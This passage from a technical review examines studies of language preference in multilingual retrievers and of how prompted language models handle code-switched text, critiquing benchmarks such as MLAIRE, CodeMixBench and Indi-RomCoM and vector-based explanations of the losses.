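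The Max@R of 651 for Chinese queries, the most dramatic result in favour of an English preference, is probably evidence of a preference for Chinese. Max@R gives the rank of whichever version of the right passage came last, but not its language. Jang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested the same model, multilingual E5-base, on XQuAD and found that it scored the Chinese version of the right passage highest for all 1,190 Chinese queries. If both teams ran the model in the same way, the version at rank 651 must be the English one, and the passages above it are likely to be mostly Chinese.

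A search system can also appear to prefer English because most of the answers are in English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined a popular set of translated questions in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*. English Wikipedia contained the passage marked as correct for 73% of the queries, compared with at most 1.4% for each of the six other languages in their table. A perfect search engine would therefore return mostly English passages on this test. Translating the queries into English also improves results, raising the share of Korean queries that found the right passage from 15.6% to 24.8%.

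Park and colleagues tried to correct for this with a regression that predicts each language's share of the results from the location of the answers, the size of each Wikipedia and other factors. They treat the remainder as the model's real preference, and report that the preference for English largely disappears in favour of the query's language, but their table supports a weaker claim. Before the correction, English had the highest score for five of the seven non-English query languages. Afterwards it still led for French, Italian and Spanish, while Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese queries favoured their own language and Korean queries very slightly favoured Japanese.

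The regression used for the correction may also remove much of the preference along with the distortion. One of the factors it adjusts for is each language's share of the top 50 results, which comes from the same retriever whose preference is being measured. This share correlates with the uncorrected preference score at above 0.99.

A simpler check uses a collection in which every passage exists in every language. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) takes the top 20 results from such a collection, removes all versions of the correct answer, and counts how many of the remaining results are in each language. None of these results is relevant, so an uneven count can't be explained by which languages the answers are in. In this test, too, multilingual E5-large favored the query's language.

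Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. BGE-M3's odd results on the Legal collection would be expected if it had two preferences of similar strength, one for English documents and one for documents in the query's language. If each preference added 0.05 to a document's score, an Arabic query would raise English and Arabic documents equally, while an English query would raise English documents by 0.10 and Arabic ones not at all. Nobody has tested this explanation. E5-large fails in both directions, which suggests that its preference for the query's language is much stronger than its preference for English.

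Training is a likely source of these differences. Jang and colleagues point out that multilingual E5's training data pairs queries with passages in the same language, while Qwen3-Embedding's also pairs queries with passages in other languages. On XQuAD, E5-large gives its highest score to the version in the query's language for 99.9% of queries, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B does so for 76.5%. Jang and colleagues offer the training explanation only as a hypothesis, because the models differ in many other ways. Roy and colleagues' experiment supports it, because they kept the model the same and changed only the pairs and batches.

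Other models do not consistently favour either English or the query's language. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranks the version in the query's language highest for 97% of Greek queries but only 53% of English ones, so it does not favour English. When it ranks another version highest, that version is often in a related language. Jina-ColBERT-v2 tends to favour East Asian languages, whatever the language of the query.

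Later stages of a search system can add further language preferences. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that rerankers favour both English and the query's language, which together make up about 60% of the documents that BGE-Reranker selected. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the relevant documents is in those languages. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that language models also tend to cite documents in the language of the question.

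### When users want results in their own language

Users may want a model to favour passages in the language of their query. Someone who searches in Thai may not be able to read Arabic, yet a score such as Max@R penalises a model for not showing both versions of a passage, even when one would be enough. Jang and colleagues cite studies of real search engines in which people preferred results in the language of their query. They also found that a language model answered questions more accurately when the passage was in the language of the question than when the same passage was in English.

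Their benchmark, MLAIRE, therefore measures language preference separately from relevance. The language preference rate (LPR) looks only at the different translations of the correct passage, and is the percentage of queries for which the query-language version has the highest score. The benchmark also records whether the top result is the right passage and whether it is in the query's language. These are some of the results on XQuAD, with every passage available in twelve languages:

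| Retriever | nDCG@20 | LPR | Top result is right and in the query's language | Top result is wrong but in the query's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 94.9 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 1.7 |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 94.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 76.5 | 72.4 | 4.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 | 3.9 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 69.9 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 6.4 |
| BM25 | 23.3 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 12.0 |

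The nDCG column counts all twelve versions as relevant, so a model needs to find most of them to score well. By that standard, E5-large is mediocre and BM25 does very poorly. For someone who reads only one language, though, E5-large is the best of the six, and even BM25 beats Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Across all 33 retrievers in the study, those with higher nDCG tend to have lower LPR (the correlation on XQuAD is −0.40).

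This defence of language bias works only when the answer exists in the user's language, as it always does in XQuAD. The cross-lingual questions that Amiraz and colleagues asked had no answers in the question's language, so E5-large's preference for that language couldn't lead to a more readable version. More than half the answers on Legal were missing from the top 20. Roy and colleagues give the example of a Thai speaker who wants to know whether a library has private meeting rooms, but only an Arabic review mentions them. A rough translation of that review is more useful to the Thai speaker than a Thai review about something else.

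The same preference can therefore be harmless or harmful depending on its size, which LPR doesn't measure. If a model added 0.001 to the score of every document in the query's language, it would choose that language whenever two versions were otherwise equal, and its LPR could approach 100 with almost no effect on other rankings. If it added 0.2, its LPR would be the same, but it would rank relevant documents in other languages much lower. This may be why Nomic's results look evenly spread in the study by Goworek and colleagues even though its LPR on XQuAD is 82. Choosing among the twelve versions at random would give about 8.

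The two goals are largely compatible. The llama-nemotron model in the table has nearly the highest nDCG and still ranks the query-language version higher 84% of the time. A search engine can also apply a language preference after retrieval, since it usually knows or can detect each document's language. It can move the Thai version of a passage above the Arabic one, but it can't show a relevant Arabic passage that the embedding model left out of the results.

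Jang and colleagues advise against using LPR as a target on its own. It may be the wrong measure for bilingual users, or for subjects on which the best sources are in another language. It also assumes that each query is in one language. The German–English question about a single European currency is in two, so there is no single query language in which to prefer documents, and the person who typed it can probably read both.

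## Prompted language models on code-switched text

A prompted language model can misread a code-switched text or favour one label, but it has no documents to rank, so a preference for documents in one language can't distort its answer. In MINERS, the mixed texts came from different datasets than the monolingual ones, which made the performance gap hard to interpret. Several later tests use the same questions with and without mixing.

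### Prompting against training in 2023

Zhang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers*, compared prompted models with much smaller models that they had fine-tuned. For sentiment, they used the same Spanish–English, Malayalam–English and Tamil–English sources as MINERS, but kept only positive and negative texts. These are F1 scores, without demonstrations for the prompted models:

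| Model | Method | Malayalam–English | Spanish–English | Tamil–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | Fine-tuned | 79.94 | 78.81 | 68.28 |
| mDeBERTa | Fine-tuned | 44.56 | 88.17 | 45.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted | 65.92 | 75.64 | 63.15 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | Prompted | 64.21 | 74.61 | 59.43 |
| mT0 13B | Prompted | 49.97 | 65.26 | 50.76 |

The best fine-tuned model beats GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14, 13 and 5 points on the three sets. But fine-tuned mDeBERTa scores slightly below 46, the majority baseline's average over the three sets, on two of them.

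These numbers compare two ways of using a model on the same code-switched text, so they don't measure how much code-switching lowers performance. Only the summarisation task had parallel English and Hindi–English conversations, and the models did consistently better on the English ones.

Adding one demonstration lowered the sentiment scores. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models treat code-switched examples as low-quality text. In MINERS, retrieved demonstrations usually raised code-switched scores, so the choice of demonstration may matter more than whether it mixes languages.

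### Foreign nouns in English questions

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote three existing tests. Belebele has multiple-choice questions about short passages, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All three tests have parallel versions in English, Arabic, German, French and Chinese, and the foreign words came from these versions.

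Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting in two separate steps:

1. Rewrite the English sentence with placeholders for nouns that could switch language.
2. Fill each placeholder with a suitable word from the sentence's translation.

The rules allow a switch only where the grammars of both languages are compatible, and English must remain the matrix language. The passages and questions are code-switched in Belebele, both sentences in XNLI, and only the questions in MMLU.

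Mohamed and colleagues tested eight open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2.5 72B. Accuracy fell in all 32 combinations of model and embedded language, by between 0.03 and 0.11 and by 0.056 on average. (In their text, the researchers give smaller drops for two cases, such as 0.01 for Mistral 7B with French nouns, where their table has 0.05.)

With Arabic nouns, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the three tests together falls from 0.59 to 0.48, and Llama 3.1 70B's falls from 0.70 to 0.66. Random guessing would score about 0.27, so the 8B model loses about a third of its margin over guessing and the 70B model loses less than a tenth.

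Arabic nouns caused the largest loss, 0.069 on average, but Chinese nouns caused a slightly smaller loss than German ones (0.049 against 0.056), although the researchers expected larger losses from languages less like English. Replacing about a fifth of the words at random, without regard to grammar, caused an average loss of 0.050, slightly less than replacing nouns. The researchers had expected random switches to do more harm than grammatical ones. The comparison with nouns isn't quite fair, because random replacement also affects words like "the" and "of", while nouns usually carry the topic.

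Adding more languages made little difference either. On MMLU, the eight models average 0.64 in English, 0.58 with nouns from two other languages, and nearly 0.58 with nouns from all four.

### English nouns in other languages

Mohamed and colleagues then reversed the roles and put English nouns into Arabic, German, French and Chinese text. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 32 combinations, stayed the same in seven and fell in one. The gains averaged 0.06 in Arabic, 0.03 in Chinese and about 0.02 in German and French. This table brings the four versions of the tests together for some of the models:

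| Model | Other language | All English | English with foreign nouns | Other language with English nouns | All in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Arabic | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| ALLaM 7B | Arabic | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Arabic | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
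| Qwen 2.5 72B | German | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | French | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

For every model, both mixed Arabic-English versions score between the all-Arabic and all-English versions. English nouns help most when a model is poor at Arabic. Mistral 7B gains 0.13, while ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, gains 0.01. As in the search experiments, mixing appears to lower scores when compared with all-English text but raise them when compared with all-Arabic text.

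The last three rows don't fit that pattern, because English with foreign nouns scores below both single-language versions. Qwen 2.5 72B scores 0.69 in English and 0.68 in French, but only 0.65 in English with French nouns. Having less English can't explain this, because the all-French version scores higher. The three full test sets contain about 20,000 questions, so a difference of 0.03 is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude may have changed the meaning of some questions when it replaced the nouns, although putting English nouns into French questions didn't lower Qwen's score. These results are better evidence than MiLQ's, which had fewer than 50 queries per language, that mixing itself can lower scores.

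### Telling the model that the text is mixed

Warning a model that a question is code-switched can help or hurt. Mohamed and colleagues put an instruction before each question saying that the question mixed English with another language. On English questions with Chinese nouns, this raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score from 0.65 to 0.72 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.67 to 0.50.

Qwen's score of 0.72 is higher than its 0.69 on plain English. However, the English scores are identical in the tables with and without the instruction, so the English questions probably had no instruction. A similar instruction might have raised those scores too.

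With Arabic nouns, the warning lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 0.47 to 0.31, not far above guessing. The extra instruction may have disrupted how the model chooses an answer, since a true statement about the text seems unlikely to make the questions so much harder to understand. Fine-tuning on mixed text gave smaller but more consistent gains.

### Knowledge questions in eleven language pairs

Yang and Chai (2025), in *CodeMixBench*, covered more languages. Their benchmark has eight tasks in 18 languages and combines 30 existing datasets with 22 that they generated. For the generated ones, GPT-4 Turbo received a question in two languages and swapped words or phrases where the two grammars line up. These are accuracies on MMLU questions, with one demonstration:

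| Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 66.30 | 85.60 | 77.20 |
| Spanish–English | 69.20 | 86.30 | 79.67 |
| French–English | 68.83 | 85.28 | 78.50 |
| Chinese–English | 60.81 | 82.97 | 73.79 |
| Hindi–English | 55.37 | 82.13 | 74.61 |
| Nepali–English | 48.78 | 76.70 | 66.52 |
| Tamil–English | 45.75 | 70.77 | 62.18 |

Mixing Spanish or French with English makes little difference to scores, but mixing in Tamil lowers them by 15 to 21 points. Yang and Chai attribute the pattern to the distance between the languages and to how much training data each has. With Hindi, GPT-3.5 Turbo drops 10.9 points and GPT-4o drops 3.5, so better models have closed part of the gap.

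The English row comes from a separate random sample of 1,000 questions, so its margin of error is two or three points. The small gains in Spanish could therefore be noise, but the losses in Tamil are too large to be. There is also no all-Tamil version for comparison. If GPT-4o scored below 70.77 on one, which it might, that would suggest the English words help.

The researchers' filtering may make the benchmark easier. They used LaBSE, an embedding model, to compare each mixed question with its two originals and dropped the question if either similarity was below 0.8. This removes bad rewrites, but it can also remove good ones that are hard for a multilingual model to interpret.

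On the other generated tasks, the stronger models again lose less. GPT-4 Turbo falls from 95.2 to 93.4 on mathematics problems and from 83.7 to 80.5 on questions about common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo falls from 80.1 to 72.7 on the mathematics problems and from 64.3 to 51.9 on the misconception questions.

On sentiment, one of the tasks with existing datasets, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 15 points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model with different instruction training. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on every other task. A low sentiment score can therefore reflect how a model responds to the prompt as well as how well it understands code-switched text.

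### Recalling facts from mixed questions

Genta Winata, who led the work on MINERS, later led a study of questions without answer options. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, took difficult factual questions in English and had GPT-5.2 mix them with twelve other languages. For Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu they made versions in both the native script and the Latin alphabet, giving 16 variants. The scores are F1:

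| Model | English | Mixed, average | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.10 | 36.83 | 8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.30 | 22.23 | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 23.70 | 20.84 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.50 | 17.21 | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.40 | 8.38 | 0% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 7.60 | 7.57 | 0% |

The researchers report an average loss of about 11% across all eleven models. This average includes models such as Qwen3 4B that answer few questions correctly in English. Their scores have little room to fall, so their near-zero losses are not evidence of robustness.

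GPT-5.2 wrote four mixed-language versions of each question. One had to keep English grammar, and another the grammar of the other language. Native speakers rated the version with the other language's grammar as more natural, at an average of 3.88 out of 5 against 2.99 for the one with English grammar. The models did slightly better with English grammar, with an average F1 of 14.9 against 14.4. A test built on English grammar could therefore underestimate the loss on the mixtures that people actually write, though the difference here was small.

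Winata and colleagues found no clear pattern across models in how the choice of script affects scores. GPT-OSS 20B's score falls from 19.2 to 11.7 when the Marathi words are written in Latin letters instead of their native script, and from 17.7 to 11.8 when the same is done with Bengali. GPT-4.1 scores almost the same with either script.

Some models write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning was always in English, even when most of the question was not. GPT-OSS 120B, used as a judge, found more errors in Qwen3 30B A3B's reasoning for mixed questions than for English ones, most often unsupported claims. This doesn't establish that bad reasoning caused the wrong answers, because a model that fails to recall a fact may make something up, which a judge would count as an unsupported claim.

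The preceding study has no versions entirely in the other languages. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions in English, in eleven Indian languages, and in a mixture of the two. For three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy in the Indian languages was up to about 0.50 lower than in English. On the mixed questions, the average gap from English was within about 0.05.

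The mixed questions keep the grammar of the Indian language but use English content words. In an invented example, "France की capital क्या है?" ("What is the capital of France?"), the two words that identify the fact are in English. So it isn't surprising that models do nearly as well on mixed questions as on English ones. Writing the native question in Latin letters helped much less, so the gain comes from the English words, not the alphabet.

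The size of the native-language gap may depend partly on the set-up. Mazumder and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens. Models often split Indian scripts into many short tokens, so this limit could cut off a correct answer written in the native script.

A prompt can also recover some of the loss. The researchers told the models to internally convert the native question into English or a mixture and to output only the answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 18% for Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi and 14% for Dravidian ones such as Tamil. Some models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters did worse with these prompts.

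### An inference test with scores near chance

One widely tested idea is that switching languages might help. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, a 2025 paper, has a passage headed "Surprising Gains from Code-Switching". The 2026 version, *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, by Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, is much more cautious.

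The test uses the same three labels as XNLI (entailment, contradiction and neutral), but its sentences come from templates. An invented example is the pair "All teachers are musicians" and "No teachers are musicians", which is a contradiction. The researchers machine-translated the English sentences into Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili, and tested every pairing of languages on 1,000 examples. "Code-switched" here means that the premise is in one language and the hypothesis in another, so no sentence mixes languages.

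With three equally common labels, a model that always answers "Neutral" scores 33.3%. Random guessing on 1,000 examples usually gives something between 30% and 36%. The English scores below are approximate, and the mixed scores cover all 30 pairings of two different languages:

| Model | English premise and hypothesis | Lowest mixed score | Highest mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 65 | 41.3 | 67.0 |
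| Phi-4 | 43 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 | 29.0 | 32.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 29 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 17 | 24.8 | 43.2 |

Gemma appears to gain most from mixing, but its 17% in English is far below the 33.3% it would get by always giving the same answer. A model scores that low only if it systematically chooses wrong labels or gives answers that the software can't read as labels. Anything that disrupts either pattern can raise the score, even if the model understands the sentences no better. Llama 3 never reaches 33.3% on a mixed pairing, so differences between its scores aren't evidence about reasoning.

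There is little evidence that mixing languages helps Phi-4 or Fanar, the two models that do clearly better than chance in English. None of Phi-4's 30 mixed pairings beats its English score. Only one of Fanar's does, a German premise with a French hypothesis, and its two-point lead is within the margin of error.

A small translation error in a word like "all", "some" or "no" can also change the correct label. Abdaljalil and colleagues checked the translations with LaBSE and found average similarities above 0.8, but they acknowledge that such errors could remain. They also list answer formats and bias toward particular labels as possible reasons for the apparent gains.

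### The language of the demonstrations

Demonstrations are usually in English, which has the most labelled data, or in the language of the text. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this choice matters, using six models with at most four billion parameters and seven tasks, including topic classification, inference and recognising paraphrases. Every prompt had four demonstrations. The datasets contain the same examples in every language, so the researchers could change the language of the demonstrations while keeping their content.

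Demonstrations in the same language as the text worked best in about 24% of cases, and English demonstrations worked worst in about 16%. Each task has between 7 and 18 candidate languages, so picking one at random would find the best in about 9% of cases. The text's own language is therefore best almost three times as often as chance would predict. With up to 17 alternatives, another language can easily score slightly higher.

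Philippy and colleagues also conclude that languages on which models do well, such as English and Spanish, make poor demonstrations, while Thai, Telugu and Bengali make good ones. They give each language a donor score, which is the average result on all other languages when the demonstrations are in that language, and a recipient score, which is the average result on texts in that language when the demonstrations are in the others. The correlation between donor and recipient scores is −0.93.

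Most or all of this correlation could come from the way the researchers calculate the scores. Suppose the language of the demonstrations makes no difference, and a model always scores 80 on English texts, 60 on German and 40 on Telugu:

| Language | Recipient score | Donor score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | (60 + 40) / 2 = 50 |
| German | 60 | (80 + 40) / 2 = 60 |
| Telugu | 40 | (80 + 60) / 2 = 70 |

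Telugu looks like the best donor and the correlation is −1 only because each language's donor score excludes its own texts. This removes the easiest texts from English's average and the hardest from Telugu's.

The same problem may affect their finding that languages with little training data make better demonstrations, a reported advantage of 0.12 standard deviations. With twelve languages, if one language's texts are one standard deviation easier, leaving out same-language pairs would lower its score as a demonstration language by 1/11, or 0.09, of a standard deviation. If the researchers left out those pairs here too, little of the advantage may be real. Comparing the demonstration languages on one fixed set of texts would avoid the problem.

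If the language of the demonstrations makes only a small difference, that would fit an older account of how demonstrations help. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that scores barely fell in twelve models. They argue that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. An example in Telugu can show the labels and the format as well as one in German. This account doesn't fit every model, since BLOOMZ 560M in MINERS scored about what it would have by copying the label of its single demonstration.

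The parts of a prompt can be in different languages. In *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, a study of five models and nine datasets, Zhang, Gautam and colleagues distinguish the demonstrations from the task instruction, the pattern that formats each text and the wording of the labels. For example, a German review could come with German demonstrations, an English instruction and the label "negativ" or "negative".

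Researchers would have to change one part of the prompt at a time to separate these effects. The inference test by Abdaljalil and colleagues keeps the instruction and labels in English for all 36 pairings, so even its all-Hindi condition contains English. Mazumder and colleagues use English demonstrations for both the English and the Indian-language questions. A low score in those conditions could partly reflect the change of language within the prompt.

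*Blessing of Multilinguality* (Tu, Xue and Shi, 2025) describes mixing demonstrations from several well-resourced languages as particularly effective when none exist in the right language. But Philippy and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that demonstrations in a single language often work better than a mixture.

### Sarcasm, sentiment and toxicity in 2026

Two studies from 2026 return to classification. Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, tested four open models on 2,344 news headlines, half of them sarcastic. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn the English headlines into Hindi–English ones. These are accuracies in percent, and guessing would score 50:

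| Model | English, no demonstrations | Mixed, no demonstrations | English, with demonstrations | Mixed, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.8 | 49.5 | 69.1 | 62.3 |
| Mistral | 60.8 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 65.5 | 58.1 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| Phi-4 | 69.5 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 60.3 |

Without demonstrations, all four models do worse on the mixed headlines, by 7 to 17 points. Llama's large drop looks like a failure to use both labels. Its F1 on the mixed headlines is 0.34, and a model that gave every headline the same label would score 0.33 if the researchers averaged F1 over the two labels. With demonstrations, Llama's accuracy rises by 13 points. Gemma's F1 on English headlines with demonstrations is also 0.34, which explains why it seems to do better on the mixed headlines in that setting.

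Some of the loss may come from the translations, because a headline whose joke no longer works in translation would be hard to classify in any language. Two annotators checked 350 translations from this dataset and a sentiment dataset and judged 15% unsatisfactory.

DistilBERT, a small model, reached 84% after training on English headlines and about 2,300 code-switched ones. The headlines come from HuffPost and the satirical site The Onion. A trained model could therefore learn to tell the two sites' styles apart, an opportunity a prompted model does not have.

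In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their benchmark mixes English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil in Latin letters, as in "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"). It has seven tasks, including sentiment, toxicity, inference and mathematics, with 100 English examples each. Each example has versions at three levels of mixing, which the researchers call 25%, 50% and 75%.

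Averaged over the tasks, Opus 4.6 falls from 68.7% in English to 61.2% at the highest level. Sarvam-30B, a model trained for Indian languages, falls from 64.2% to 56.1%, and the small Mistral-3B loses 17.5 points. The gap therefore persisted in Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, which newer models have since replaced.

Das and colleagues found sentiment the most consistent task across models and toxicity one of the hardest. They suggest that the vocabulary of product reviews helps with sentiment, and that tasks requiring an explanation suffer less than tasks such as toxicity detection. But the amount of mixing differs enormously between tasks. The researchers' index, which they describe as the proportion of English words replaced, has these averages:

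| Task | "25%" level | "75%" level |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Inference | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Toxicity | 0.85 | 0.98 |

By this measure, the sentiment texts are still about 90% English at the highest level, while the toxicity texts contain almost no English despite having the same label. The sentiment scores may be stable because so little of the text changed. A model's low score on toxicity could reflect trouble with romanised Indian languages, with judging toxicity or with mixing. The average for Opus 4.6 combines tasks with almost no mixing and one with almost no English, so it is a poor estimate of how the model would handle an ordinary mixed product review or a hateful comment.

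## What the models' vectors show about the causes

nDCG@10 could fall by the same amount whether a model misinterprets the words in a mixed query or interprets them correctly but ranks documents in another language higher. To find the cause, researchers also study the vectors, mostly by comparing where a model places the same sentence in two languages and in a mixture of both.

### Four candidate causes

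The simplest explanation is that the text is unfamiliar. Models split words they don't know into fragments, and a fragment that was rare in training has a poorly learned vector. Hindi typed in Latin letters could easily have this problem, because a model may have seen करना ("to do") thousands of times but "karna" hardly ever.

Another possibility is that vectors encode a text's language along with its meaning, so two texts in the same language get more similar vectors than their meanings justify. It is also possible that few of the training pairs cross languages. English makes up most of the training text, so a model may represent English better than other languages and rely on the English words in code-switched text.

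| Cause | What should follow if it matters most |
|---|---|
| Rare word fragments | Losses shrink once a model has read more text of the same kind, even without translations |
| Language recorded in the vector | Losses are large in mixed-language collections and small when all documents share a language |
| Few training pairs across languages | Models trained on translations lose less |
| Dominance of English | Replacing English words does more harm than replacing other words, and mixed text lies closer to English |

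The causes can also combine. For instance, training only on same-language pairs puts little pressure on a model to remove language information from its vectors.

### Meaning plus a language offset

The idea that a vector records language can be written as a sum of two parts, one for the meaning m and one for the language, the offset o:

v(text) = m(text) + o(language)

For a query q in language A and a document d in language B, the dot product then has four terms:

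v(q) · v(d) = m(q) · m(d) + o(A) · o(B) + m(q) · o(B) + o(A) · m(d)

If meaning and language lie in orthogonal directions in the space, the last two terms are zero. The term o(A) · o(B) is then b(query language, document language), the term that ranked three English passages above the Arabic answer in the earlier example.

In two dimensions, let the first number be how much a text is about currency and the second its language, 0.6 for English and −0.6 for German. An English query about the euro is at (0.8, 0.6). These are its scores for three invented articles:

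| Article | Vector | From meaning | From language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The euro, in German | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| Tourism, in German | (0.3, −0.6) | 0.24 | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Tourism, in English | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.24 | +0.36 | 0.60 |

With the offset, the English article on tourism ranks above the German article on the euro, which would come first by meaning alone. Scaling the vectors to length one would change the scores but not the order.

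Suppose code-switching moves the query to (0.8, 0), halfway between the languages. Language then adds nothing to the scores, and the article on the euro comes first with 0.64, so mixing helps in this example. Like b, a language offset doesn't change the order of documents that are all in one language. It could explain why English questions fail to retrieve Arabic laws, but not why code-switching lowers scores in CSR-L, where all the documents are in English.

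The offset could explain those losses only if it overlapped with meaning. The term o(A) · m(d) would then differ between documents in the same language, raising some documents' scores on every query in language A.

### Clusters in plots of the vectors

Winata and colleagues plotted the vectors of 200 sentences from NusaX with t-SNE, a method that reduces vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Multilingual E5-large puts translations of the same sentence into small clusters. XLM-R base groups sentences into large clusters by language, even for languages that were not in its training data.

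E5-large is an XLM-R model with further contrastive training, which is probably why it finds more translations than the smaller XLM-R in the plot. Its larger size can't explain the difference, because the large XLM-R finds even fewer translations than the small one.

E5-large could still have a language offset despite the plot. Most of the 200 sentences that aren't translations of each other probably differ a lot in meaning, so translations would stay closest together even with a moderate offset. A collection of laws contains many passages on nearly the same subject, so the same offset could determine their ranking. This would explain why E5-large produces neat clusters but performs poorly on the Arabic–English collections.

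Zeng and colleagues plotted the original and code-switched queries from Touché and TREC-COVID in three dimensions, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which vectors vary most. The two sets of queries form separate clusters with the English model e5-large-v2 but overlap much more with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. On Touché, the distance between the centres of the two sets is 0.25 for e5-large-v2 and 0.20 for Qwen. The researchers suggest that the greater stability of Qwen's vectors contributes to its smaller performance losses.

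Two models and 49 queries are weak evidence for that. The distances are also hard to compare across models, which differ in how widely they spread their vectors. A shift of 0.25 is large in a model where unrelated queries are usually 0.5 apart, but small in one where they are usually 1.2 apart.

The distance between the centres is also an incomplete measure, because it is the length of the average shift from an original query to its mixed version. Shifts that differ from query to query can cancel out in that average, though they may do more damage than a shift shared by all queries. If every query shifted by the same vector c, the score of document d would change by c · d for every query. This would lower nDCG@10 only if it raised some documents' scores relative to others, and the same documents should then rise for every mixed query. Counting which documents rise would therefore help to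 distinguish a shared shift from shifts that vary by query.

### Between the two monolingual vectors

Zhu and colleagues measured the shift for each query separately, using English queries, their Chinese translations and mixed versions written by a language model. They drew a line from the English vector to the Chinese one and calculated how far along it the mixed vector lies (r) and how far off it (δ):

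r = (e_mix − e_en) · (e_zh − e_en) / ‖e_zh − e_en‖²

δ = ‖(e_mix − e_en) − r · (e_zh − e_en)‖ / ‖e_zh − e_en‖

The value of r is 0 at the English vector and 1 at the Chinese one. Suppose the English query is at (0.8, 0.6), the Chinese one at (0.8, −0.6) and the mixed one at (1, 0). Then r is 0.5 and δ is 0.17. The mixed vector is exactly the average of the other two, scaled to length one. A small nonzero δ is unavoidable here because vectors of length one lie on a circle, and the straight line between the English and Chinese vectors cuts across it.

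The median r rose roughly in proportion to the share of Chinese in the query, while δ stayed small. The vector of a mixed query therefore usually lies about where its share of Chinese would place it, which would be surprising if mixing produced gibberish.

A small δ can still be harmful. Averaged vectors lie as close to the line as possible, and at a 50% mix they scored about six points higher than mixed text. Averages at 30%, 50% and 70% all did well, so a mixed query in that range should too if its vector stays near the line. The six-point gap probably comes from the part of the vector that δ measures, or from a minority of badly written queries that a median does not reflect.

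Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why English was the best language to mix in for all 13 others. They suggest that models represent English most richly because it dominates the training data, so adding English moves a query towards a better part of the vector space. But mMARCO's queries were written in English, and the Arabic or Chinese versions may have lost some meaning in translation. Adding the English vector could restore that meaning, even in a model that represented all languages equally well. A test with queries originally written in Arabic would separate the two explanations.

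Among language pairs without English, mixing helped less when the two languages differed more in structure (rank correlation −0.41 over 44 settings). The correlation is modest, but English dominance can't explain it.

Kim and colleagues looked at single tokens in their late-interaction model, Cross-Distill, using a German query about intellectual property rights as an example. In the mixed-language version of the query, the tokens of "Intellectual Property Rights" closely match tokens in a relevant English passage. In the German version, the model splits "Intellektuelle Eigentumsrechte" into fragments such as "Intellekt" and "Eigen", whose best matches are weaker.

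This is consistent with fragments being the problem, but it comes from one query and one passage, and it doesn't show how the scores of other passages change. The English tokens may also match irrelevant English passages more closely, and the right passage rises in the ranking only if its score increases more than theirs.

### Hindi, English and a mixture of the two

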